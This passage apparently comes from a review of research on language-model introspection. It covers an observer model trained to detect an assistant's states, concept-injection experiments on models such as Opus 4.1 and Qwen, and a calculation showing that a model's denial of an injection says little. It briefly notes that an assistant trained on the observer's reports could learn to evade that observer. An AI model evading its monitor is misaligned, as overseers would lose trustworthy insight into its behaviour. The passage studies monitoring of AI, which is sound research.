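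Training the observer also changed the assistant, although the researchers had tried to keep its behaviour fixed. Asking the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. The researchers don't know whether the assistant's behaviour had become easier to recognise or its self-reports had improved. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

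### Access, inference and habit

The injection experiments are the best evidence that models have limited access to their own states. In the study by Zou and colleagues, models located the altered token. A reader could not have done this from the text alone, and a habit of speech cannot explain it either. The experiments show access only to a few strong, artificial disturbances, at rates that depend heavily on the model and the question.

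Inference from text better explains most reports about ordinary behaviour. Outsiders matched or beat the models at predicting temperature and future behaviour, and simple classifiers predicted much of what the models reported about their beliefs.

A model's habits of speech affect whether it mentions a state and how it describes that state. Lindsey tested pretrained models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and none of them detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. A document about introspection got Qwen to report what it had previously denied.

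One report can combine all of these. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about constellations, which the injection explains. The model also described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". Nobody can verify that detail, and it may come from the way people write about their thoughts.

A denial therefore tells an operator very little. Suppose half of all runs contain an injection, and the model reports 20% of them with no false alarms. After a denial, the chance that the run contained one is:

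(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The denial has lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%, whereas a report of an injection would have made it almost certain.
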